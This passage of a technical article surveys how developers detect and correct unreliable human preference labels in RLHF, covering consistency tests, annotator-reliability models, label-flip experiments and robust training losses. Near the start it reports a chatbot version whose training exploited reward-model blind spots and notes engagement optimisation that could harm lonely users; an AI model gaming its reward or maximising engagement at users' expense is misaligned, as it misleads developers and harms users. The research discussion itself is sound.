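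Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. Other figures in their paper make this plausible. They asked annotators to chat with the characters and choose between alternative replies, then tested whether reward models could predict the choices. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted choices in the next three batches of these chats with 50% to 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. By December, a reward model also trained on newer data predicted choices in the latest batch with 67% accuracy. A reward model can therefore go out of date within weeks, as the chatbot and its conversations change.

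The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit and engagement improved again, but the team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data, so the limit may not fully explain the improvement. The 65% limit is based on only one clear failure, so it is a rule of thumb for this product and not a general threshold.

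The reward model isn't responsible for every bad habit either, though developers often blame it. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Nie and colleagues tested whether the conversation history could also be a cause. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Emojis alone can't explain why version 12 failed, since version 11 was one of the most successful.

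In version 12, unlike in Wen's experiment, the reward model's scores did not match users' behaviour, so the developers could detect the failure from that behaviour. They would not have been able to do so if the chatbot had become more engaging in a way that was bad for its users. A lonely person who stays up until two in the morning talking to a character and comes back the next night raises both breadth and depth, as does someone who has a good time and sleeps well. Meta describes the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but breadth and depth do not measure well-being, and a seven-day test is too short to show most of the ways a chatbot might improve or damage it.

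## Detecting feedback that carries no preference

Meta released version 12 of its chatbot to users before discovering that it had failed. Developers can also check feedback before training on it. The available checks depend on whether they have one user, several users, or questions with known answers.

### Tests that need only one user

The simplest check is to ask the same question twice. A user who is right with probability p gives the same answer both times with probability

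a = p² + (1 − p)²

because the answers match when both are right or both are wrong. Guessers match themselves 50% of the time. Users who are right 90% of the time match themselves 82% of the time, but those who are right 61% of the time manage only 52%, so they look almost exactly like guessers. Such a user would need about 1,150 repeated pairs to have a 95% chance of matching more than half the time. If the developer knew the right answers, 53 questions would give the same chance of a score above half.

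Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At least 20 other items should come between an item and its repeat, so that annotators don't answer from memory. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If a developer uses 20 repeats and requires at least 15 matching answers, 2% of guessers pass, compared with 86% of users with 90% accuracy. But the test also rejects 82% of users with 75% accuracy, whose answers contain useful information.

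A user who always picks the second option will give perfectly consistent answers if repeated comparisons present the options in the same order. Swapping the order reveals the habit, because the user then contradicts every earlier answer. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2020) guarded against this habit in *The perceptual limitations of troubleshooting hearing-aids based on patients’ descriptions* by playing the adjusted sentence first in half of the comparisons.

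Asking users to choose between identical items shows how they answer when there is nothing to judge. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. If users may answer "no difference", the test also shows how often they report a preference without cause. It does not show whether they can judge real differences, since someone who always answers "no difference" gets a perfect score.

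A developer can also look for circular choices, in which a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This test doesn't repeat any comparison, so the user can't just repeat a remembered answer. Two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three comparisons are circular, so users who guess produce a circle 25% of the time. Suppose the three options are evenly spaced in utility and the user picks the better of two neighbouring options 75% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the user then picks the best option over the worst 90% of the time and produces a circle 11% of the time. If accuracy on neighbouring options falls to 61%, the user produces a circle 22% of the time, which is again hard to tell from guessing.

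Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has not always made a mistake. Quinn's self-torturer has circular preferences, because he prefers each tiny increase in pain that comes with more money but prefers where he started to where he ends up. Anyone who weighs different qualities in different comparisons may have circular preferences too. A circle that includes "no difference" answers is even weaker evidence of a mistake, because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In Luce's example, a person can't taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee but can taste many.

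The table shows how four users would score on these tests if the developer randomises the order of options in the circle test.

| User | Matches, same order | Matches, swapped order | Circular choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the second option | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Right 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% | 11% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

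The last user gets the best scores but may know nothing about which answer is better. All three tests measure consistency, so they can't detect a consistent mistake.

Response times mainly help detect carelessness. Someone who chooses between two 300-word answers after five seconds can't have read them. A long pause is harder to interpret, since it could mean careful thought about a close call or just an interruption. Taking longer doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Wen's experiment, evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF and made more mistakes about them.

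### Estimating reliability from agreement

With several users, a developer can compare each person's answers with everyone else's. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which aimed to estimate how often people make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true entries.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer the same 100 comparisons, and either option is equally likely to be better. All three agree on 44. Ana disagrees with the other two on 12, Ben on 14 and Cleo on 30. A simplified version of the method, with one accuracy for each person, works like this:

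1. Guess the true answers by taking the majority each time.
2. Score each person against those guesses. Ana gets 88%, Ben 86% and Cleo 70%.
3. Re-estimate the answers, giving each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the person's score. The weights are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.8. When Cleo disagrees with the others, their answer now has a probability of 95%. When Ana disagrees, the majority's answer has only 66%.
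4. Score everyone again, counting an answer with a probability of 66% as 0.66 of a correct answer. Ana now gets 86%, Ben 84% and Cleo 63%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", settles on scores of 90%, 80% and 60%. Ana's vote then outweighs Ben's and Cleo's together, so on the 12 comparisons where Ana disagrees with both, the method favors Ana's answer over the majority's, giving it a probability of 60%.

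For three people, the result also follows directly from how often each pair agrees. If Ana and Ben have accuracies p_A and p_B and agree at rate a, then

(2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1) = 2a − 1

Ana and Ben agree on 74 of the 100 comparisons, so the right side is 0.48, which equals 0.8 × 0.6. The other two pairs give similar equations. The three equations determine the three accuracies, except that subtracting each accuracy from 100% leaves every product unchanged, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same pattern of agreement. The method arrives at 90%, 80% and 60% because it starts from the majority.

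The full method handles questions with more than two answers. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, it gives each person a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. It can therefore represent an annotator who rarely calls a harmless reply harmful but misses half the harmful ones. It assumes that each person's behaviour stays constant and that errors are independent once the true answer is known.

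Dawid and Skene's model treats all questions with the same true answer as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, that sets the probability of a correct answer to 1/(1 + exp(−αd)), where α is the person's ability and d is how easy the question is. When d is near zero, everyone guesses, so a mistake hardly lowers anyone's estimated ability.

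### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a wrong answer is so polished that each of three people prefers it 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6% of the time. On a set of such questions, any two people agree 68% of the time, just as they would if each were right 80% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method therefore rates all three as 80% reliable, when their true accuracy is 20%. When they are unanimous, it is 98.5% sure that they are right, and 98.5% of the time they are wrong.

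A few such questions can go unnoticed among ordinary ones. If people are right 90% of the time on four questions in five and only 20% on the fifth, their overall accuracy is 76%, but the simplified method estimates 88%. Its model reproduces the pattern of agreement exactly, so a developer who checked the fit would see nothing wrong. Adding more people would not show which answer was right, but it would eventually reveal the poor fit, because no single accuracy would explain how often people answered unanimously or split almost evenly.

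Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study this problem with pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent judges share an error on 0.5% of false claims. If the better judge's errors are all shared, the figure is 5%, ten times higher.

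Some shared errors show up as contradictions. A judge who agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and a developer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses judges who accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of judges who are right. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

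Judges may agree on a label because it is correct or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026) keeps both explanations open as judgments come in. This is more cautious than treating agreement as proof that the label is correct, but the system still needs evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

People's predictions of one another's answers can sometimes provide evidence that the majority is wrong. Suppose 65% of a group answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group predicts on average that 75% will. More people answered "no" than the group expected (35% rather than 25%), which suggests that some people know the capital is Harrisburg and also know that others get it wrong. The method fails if nobody recognizes the mistake.

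### Questions with known answers

A developer who knows the right answers can check feedback against them without relying on agreement between users. If each question offers a right answer and a polished wrong one, users who choose the wrong one 80% of the time will get about four out of 20 questions right. They have an 80% chance of scoring five or fewer, compared with 2% for users who guess. A score well below half suggests a systematic error, which repeating questions and checking whether users agree can both miss.

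Choosing the questions is difficult because developers tend to use ones they can easily answer, and annotators who do well on these may still miss subtle errors. A developer who shares the annotators' blind spot will make the same mistakes in the answer key.

Matters of taste have no correct answers to test against. An audiologist knows which of two sounds has more gain and can test whether a patient hears the difference, but doesn't know which one the patient should prefer. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer cite a study in which 83% of participants perceived a difference between hearing-aid settings, but only 25% had reliable preferences between them. Many participants would have passed a known-answer test of hearing even though their preferences carried little information.

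### Detection by misfit

A learner can also detect when none of the preferences it can represent explains what the user did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this check into a robot arm that moves a coffee cup. In one version, the robot could represent preferences for moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop.

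The robot estimates the weights on these three features together with β, which measures how closely choices follow utility. To keep β separate from the weights, Bobu and colleagues fix the weights' overall size. If some set of weights makes the person's movement likely, the robot infers those weights and a high β. If no weights do, a β near zero fits best. At β = 0, every movement is equally likely whatever the weights are, so the robot keeps its previous estimate of them.

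Twelve people guided the robot arm through demonstrations. When they kept the arm away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence (β) in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, it gave low β to every set of weights. These people had a clear preference, so the low β showed only that the robot could not represent it.

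The method failed when the missing preference resembled one the robot could represent. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, and combining all the demonstrations lowered that confidence. A reward model could fail in the same way when annotators prefer polished wrong answers. Because it can represent a preference for polish, it can fit their choices well, and the good fit gives no sign that the choices are unreliable.

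To handle corrections in real time, the robot compares the person's push with the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is proportional to

1/(F² − F*²)

where F is the strength of the actual push and F* is the strength of the weakest one. Suppose someone twists the cup upright with a push of 5 units, which also happens to lower it a little. If a push of 1 unit would have lowered it just as far, lowering the cup was probably not the purpose. The estimate of β is then about 24 times smaller than it would be if the weakest push had been 4.9 units.

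Another 12 people tested this method against one with a fixed β. They corrected either the height or the angle of the cup, and on half of the tasks the robot could not represent the feature they were correcting. On those tasks, the new method brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what they had been told to teach. On the other tasks, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They were aged 18 to 30, and ten had technical backgrounds. The researchers told them what to prefer, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people who are unsure what they want.

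### Different reasons for inconsistent answers

An inconsistent answer does not explain itself. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types:

- **Non-attitudes** are answers from people who have no preference but respond because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences** are opinions that people form on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from a failure of the procedure, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task.
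- **Genuine preferences** reflect the person's values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

Their main example of a non-attitude is the annotator who gave "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave the same exchange very different scores, they class four as measurement artefacts. In one of these, a chatbot repeated the user's message, and the annotator scored the reply 47 once and 1 another time. They class only one case as a genuine but unsettled preference.

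Scores alone do not separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. The average gap between repeated scores was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the content could support a preference. This is a reasonable question, but the answer depends on the researcher's judgement. They observe that inconsistent scores for generic messages were all non-attitudes, but this follows largely from their rule.

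Researchers looked for constructed preferences by comparing scores for differently worded versions of the same request. They used a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

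Average scores can hide these swings. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators scored the two more than 30 points apart. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording shifted scores in one direction overall, though a careful reader might see a real difference in danger between them. Three pairs are too few to estimate how common such effects are.

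Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This probably overstates inconsistency, because they matched the pairs by the similarity of the prompts, and two answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores. Among 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical answers.

Consistency tests miss annotators who consistently misread the question. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Each gives stable answers, so a developer who compares them will mistake their different readings for different values. To detect this, researchers can interview annotators about how they understood the question, or test whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

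### What filtering does

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. The harm data had no exact repeats, so they divided how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, by how much that person's scores varied across randomly chosen prompts. They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

They report that filtering out annotators with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering also made the average verdict stricter, because the less consistent half had given lower harm scores.

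However, the ratio may be a poor measure of guessing. A privacy theme might include both a question about an executive's university degree and a request for children's personal details. Someone who scores the first 5 and the second 95 has judged them carefully, but will have a higher variance within the theme than someone who gives every privacy question 60. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who draw distinctions within a theme.

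Some of the reversals may also come from changing the group of annotators, regardless of their consistency. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight in training, produces a better reward model.

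Developers can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people. In a statistical model of 97 annotators, age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

### Swapped choices that people defend

Wu tested whether annotators' explanations of their choices show that they meant them. The study used 50 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each made 20 comparisons between short chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. After some choices, Wu showed participants one response on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked why it was better. On four trials per person, this was the response they had rejected.

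Participants reported the switch in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine people missed all four switches. In one trial, a participant chose a response that referred to Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The next page displayed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

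Psychologists call this choice blindness. Participants' justifications for unnoticed swaps were no different in length or timing from those for genuine choices, so length and timing would not help a developer find the swaps. But some participants remembered what they had chosen. In 69 trials, they described the response they had originally picked, while in 42 they described the one that had replaced it. In another 71, they wrote something vague, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the manipulation afterwards. Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing, and others may have written their reasons without rereading the response on the page.

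The 91% is not an estimate of how many recorded preferences are wrong, because ordinary annotation systems record the first click and do not swap the response afterwards. They also often keep both responses on the screen, whereas Wu's participants saw only one. The experiment does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone holds the preference they are explaining. Language models are not an easy substitute, since most of those Wu tested usually abandoned their choice when told to reconsider.

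### Bad labels that accuracy does not reveal

In a separate experiment, Wu tested whether developers would notice bad labels by examining the reward model trained on them. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The test set kept its original labels.

| Labels reversed at random | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
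|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The Bradley–Terry model explains why accuracy changes so little. If people prefer A with probability p and a share s of labels is reversed at random, the recorded preference for A becomes

½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

As long as s is below one half, A still wins more often, so a model with enough data still ranks it first, but the gap in scores shrinks. When p is 75%, reversing 30% of labels lowers the recorded preference to 60% and shrinks the score gap by 63%. In Wu's experiment, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

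A smaller gap is harmless if the ranking stays the same, but with limited data some rankings changed. At 10% corruption, the smaller model reversed 11.3% of the rankings made by the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because nearly as many of these reversals corrected a mistake as introduced one. Even retraining on the original labels would probably have changed some rankings.

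Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies to 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared at 50%. But every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of two. The model trained with half its labels reversed tended to give longer replies higher scores, so its scores were not entirely random.

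Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the clearest ones left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. That explanation seems incomplete, because a reversed label on a clear pair should also force a large correction. The test was also harsher than ordinary guessing, because Wu reversed every close call selected, whereas an annotator who guesses gets about half of them wrong.

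Wu could detect the corruption, but only with resources that developers usually lack. Wu detected every level of corruption, including 10%, by comparing five models trained on corrupted labels with five trained on the original labels. Comparing one model of each kind revealed 10% corruption in 64% of attempts and 20% corruption every time. A developer with a single reward model and no clean reference would know only the model's accuracy, and could not tell that it had fallen by 0.9 points.

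Even Wu's reference was not really clean. In HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. If both groups make independent errors at the same rate, the formula for repeated answers gives a higher error rate of about 25% for each group. Some of the disagreements may instead be real differences in preference, which the agreement rate cannot separate from mistakes.

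## Weighting, correcting and discarding doubtful answers

A developer who knows that some answers are wrong can give doubtful answers less weight, correct for the mistakes on average, or discard the doubtful answers. Each remedy depends on an assumption about how the mistakes are distributed. The simplest assumption is that the flip rate ε is the same for every person and every pair of options.

### What a constant flip rate costs

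When users choose between options A and B, each reversed answer moves a vote from one option to the other. As with the labels Wu reversed, the margin over an even split shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its true size. The number of answers needed for a reliable majority is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many. The last column of the table shows how many answers would identify the majority preference with 95% reliability if 61% of users prefer A.

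| Flip rate | Margin that remains | Answers needed, relative to no flips | Answers needed when 61% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 53 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 | 85 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 | 350 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 | 5,600 |

The last column grows slightly faster than the ratio because answers also vary a little more as the split approaches fifty-fifty. At a flip rate of 50% the margin is zero, so no number of answers is enough.

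### Three ways to change the loss

Extra answers reduce the scatter, but a learner that ignores the flips will still underestimate how strongly people prefer A, however much data it collects. The developer can fix this by changing the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. In the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a recorded answer y is ℓ(y) = −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The loss for the opposite answer is ℓ(−y).

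*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. It was designed for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, but the idea works for any loss of this kind:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(−y)]/(1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, suppose the true answer is y. The learner records y with probability 1 − ε and −y with probability ε, so the expected corrected loss is

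{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(−y)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−y) − εℓ(y)]}/(1 − 2ε)

The ℓ(−y) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(y) multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε then gives ℓ(y), the loss on a clean answer.

The developer has to supply ε. If the true rate is ε but the developer assumes e, the same algebra leaves a residual flip rate of (ε − e)/(1 − 2e). Assuming 10% when the true rate is 20% leaves 12.5%, which is better than not correcting at all. Assuming 20% when the true rate is 10% leaves −17%. If 90% of users prefer A, the learner then behaves as if 103% did, and it can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the scores of A and B without limit. As long as both rates are below 50%, the options stay in the right order, so a misjudged ε mainly distorts the learner's confidence. That distortion matters in RLHF because training weighs the size of the score gaps against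 the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Label smoothing, an older and simpler remedy, treats each answer as slightly uncertain by using the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(y) + εℓ(−y). *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) calls the DPO version "conservative" and points out that it is biased. Smoothing has the same effect as flipping the answers a second time. With a flip rate of 20%, the flips leave 60% of the margin, and smoothing reduces that to 36%. Smoothing therefore doesn't undo the flips, but it keeps the options in order and stops the model from becoming certain of anything, which helps when data are scarce.

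The third option is to let the model predict the true preference, pass that prediction through the flips, and compare the result with the recorded answer. The loss is then

−log[(1 − ε)P(y) + εP(−y)]

which also recovers the true preference if ε is right. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare the losses by how hard each one pushes the model towards a recorded answer. The table applies their formulas with ε at 20%.

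| Probability the model gives to the recorded answer | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Flips built into the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The corrected loss pushes the model hardest towards the answers it rates least likely, and relies on opposing pushes from other answers to cancel the resulting errors. With few answers, the errors may not cancel. The loss also keeps pushing when the model's prediction already matches the answer, so a model large enough to memorise its training data can lower the loss without limit. Including the chance of a flipped answer in the model's prediction instead gives very unlikely answers almost no influence. This works well once the model is roughly right, but a model that starts out wrong will learn little from the answers that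 could have corrected it.

### Throwing away surprising answers

Some methods go further and discard answers that fit badly. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that learn from comparisons between short clips of their movements. Suppose the reward model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 90%. A reversed answer then gets at most 10%, so its loss is at least 2.3, while no correct answer has a loss above about 0.1. RIME sets a threshold from the largest loss among the answers it last accepted as correct, plus an allowance for fluctuations that narrows as training goes on. It trains on answers below the threshold and discards those above it, except that it reverses and keeps any answer with a loss above 6.9, which means the model gave that answer less than one chance in 1,000.

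The filter depends on a model that learned from the answers the filter kept, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. It also can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives each a probability of 50%, because both then have the same loss of 0.69. RIME therefore trains the reward model, before any comparisons arrive, to predict the bonus that the robot earns for exploring.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with a simulated teacher that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. When 30% of answers were wrong, a simulated arm trained with RIME pressed a button successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, a standard method that treats every answer as correct. Label smoothing reached 28%. A simpler filter that drops up to 30% of the answers with the highest losses reached 74%, so most of the gain on this task came from discarding answers, not from RIME's particular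 threshold. With half as many answers, RIME's success rate fell to 39%. On a running task, averaged over error rates from 10% to 30%, RIME did no better than PEBBLE.

Five students with no background in robotics also compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. They disagreed with an expert-written scoring rule nearly 40% of the time. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 of their answers, and far outscored PEBBLE. If the students had been 40% likely to err on every pair, those 100 answers would have been worth about four error-free ones. The students probably got the clear cases right and made most of their mistakes on close calls.

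A surprising answer can also be an honest one. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes a trimmed fit, which drops a share ε of the answers, choosing the utilities and the remaining answers that fit each other best. Suppose 100 people compare two options, 75 prefer A, 25 prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. With ε at 10%, a trimmed fit drops ten of the votes for B, because they fit worst, and estimates that 83% of people prefer A. With ε at 20%, the estimate rises to 94%.

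Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every answer but allow for some being corrupted. Their method, R3M, can add an offset to the utility gap behind any answer. It penalizes each offset in proportion to its size, so most stay at zero. With a penalty of 0.7 per unit, only answers to which the model gives less than a 30% chance get an offset, and the push from such an answer, in the units of the table above, can't exceed 0.7. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M finds the true utilities as data accumulate, provided the number of corrupted answers grows more slowly than the total. This condition would hold if bad answers rose from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, but not if 5% of answers were wrong however many were collected, so the guarantee suits occasional sabotage or software faults better than ordinary human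 error.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs and people

An annotator is more likely to make a mistake when comparing two 800-word answers than two single sentences. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, therefore estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. It uses the third loss above and calculates ε with a logistic formula based on the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model currently scores them. Training alternates between improving the language model and the flip formula. If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, training pushes the model towards the opposite of the recorded preference.

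With 40% of the labels in a public dataset reversed, a small language model trained with FA-DPO still identified the better answer 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the best competing method and 52% for ordinary DPO. However, the test suited FA-DPO, because the researchers chose which labels to reverse using a formula based on features of each pair of answers, largely their length, and FA-DPO was designed to look for flips that depend on length. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Real annotators' errors may not follow such a regular pattern. When the researchers left the labels as they were, the model trained with FA-DPO identified the better answer more often than the one trained with ordinary DPO (73% against 68%), but its own answers won comparisons no more often.

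A deeper difficulty is that one recorded percentage can have many explanations. Suppose 40% of answers favour the more detailed of two long replies. It may be that 40% of people prefer it and nobody made a mistake, or that 90% prefer it and 62.5% of the answers were reversed, which also gives 40%. The learner can distinguish these cases only by making assumptions about how preferences and flip rates vary across pairs, and if those assumptions are wrong, it may reverse a real preference. Xu and colleagues prove that their flip formula converges to the right values, but the proof assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences.

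Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead gave each person their own flip rate. Their method, Crowd-BT, estimates these rates together with the utilities, using agreement between people much as Dawid and Skene's method does. People don't need to judge the same pairs, because the utilities connect one comparison to another. By the formula above, one answer from someone with a 10% flip rate is worth about four from someone with a 30% flip rate, so weighting people can be cheaper than recruiting more of them.

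*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) introduces BBQ, a successor to Crowd-BT that assumes each person makes a real judgement with probability q and otherwise guesses at random. Half of the guesses are right, so the flip rate is (1 − q)/2. BBQ weights each answer by the probability that it is a real judgement. If q is 0.6, that weight is 73% when the model gives the recorded answer a 90% chance, and 23% when the model gives it a 10% chance. Each step of the estimation is guaranteed not to worsen the fit, a guarantee that Crowd-BT lacks. But BBQ's flip rate can never exceed 50%, so it treats someone who is wrong 90% of the time as a guesser, whereas Crowd-BT can reverse that person's answers and use them.

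### Reversing a contrary source

A person who is wrong 90% of the time provides as much information as one who is right 90% of the time, as long as the learner knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method that gives each source k a trust value α_k that can be negative:

P(source k picks A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−α_k(u_A − u_B)))

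This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate β for each source. If α_k is positive, the learner treats the source's answers as evidence for the chosen option. If it is near zero, the answers have almost no effect, and if it is negative, they count as evidence for the other option. Unlike in Crowd-BT, mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility grows, so the formula suits people who struggle with close calls better than it suits people who occasionally press the wrong button.

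The formula uses only the product of trust and utility difference, so reversing the sign of every trust value and every utility leaves all the predictions unchanged. The same predictions can therefore come from a version with three honest sources and one contrary one, or from a version with three contrary sources and one honest one, in which the robot learns to do the opposite of what people wanted. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, and in both methods the majority determines which version is learned. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every source and all utilities at zero, so the first steps of training follow whichever side has more votes.

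The results depended heavily on the starting point. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable sources and one contrary one, the learner found the right version every time from the equal start. When it started with large random utilities, it found the right version in only 36% of runs, because it gave more weight to sources that agreed with those utilities. With one reliable source and three contrary ones, the equal start failed every time.

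In simulated robot tasks, one contrary source out of four stopped PEBBLE from learning to sweep an object into a hole. Signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, and RIME about half as often. A contrary source could be more useful than a guessing one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the learner scored 533 with two reliable sources, two guessers and one contrary source, but 263 with two reliable sources and three guessers. When a source reversed its answers only some of the time, the learner could gain little by inverting them, and its trust in that source fell towards zero.

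All of these sources were programs, and a program that always gives the wrong answer is easier to find than a person who does. People who consistently disagree with the majority usually want something different. A learner that allows negative trust could assign it to the quarter of hearing-aid listeners who disliked extra bass, and count their complaints as votes for more of it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing dissenters' answers could override valid preferences. If most annotators share a blind spot, the learner would reverse the answers of the one who notices the mistake. A few questions with known answers would determine the sign of each annotator's trust without relying on a majority, though Hosseini and colleagues leave this to future work.

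### From reliability scores to training weights

Estimating reliability doesn't tell the developer how to train on a pair that reliable people disagree about. Ordinary DPO treats a three-to-two vote exactly like a unanimous one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a method called RGPO that carries the disagreement through to the loss:

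1. Turn each annotator's judgement into a vote for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.
2. Use Dawid and Skene's procedure to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and the probable true preference for each pair.
3. Give each annotator a reliability score, the average probability of voting correctly when the truth is "first", "second" or "tie".
4. Label each pair with its most probable preference, and drop the pair if that is a tie.
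5. Set the tie votes aside, weight the others by reliability, and find the shares P₁ and P₂ behind the two answers. The agreement is s = 1 + P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
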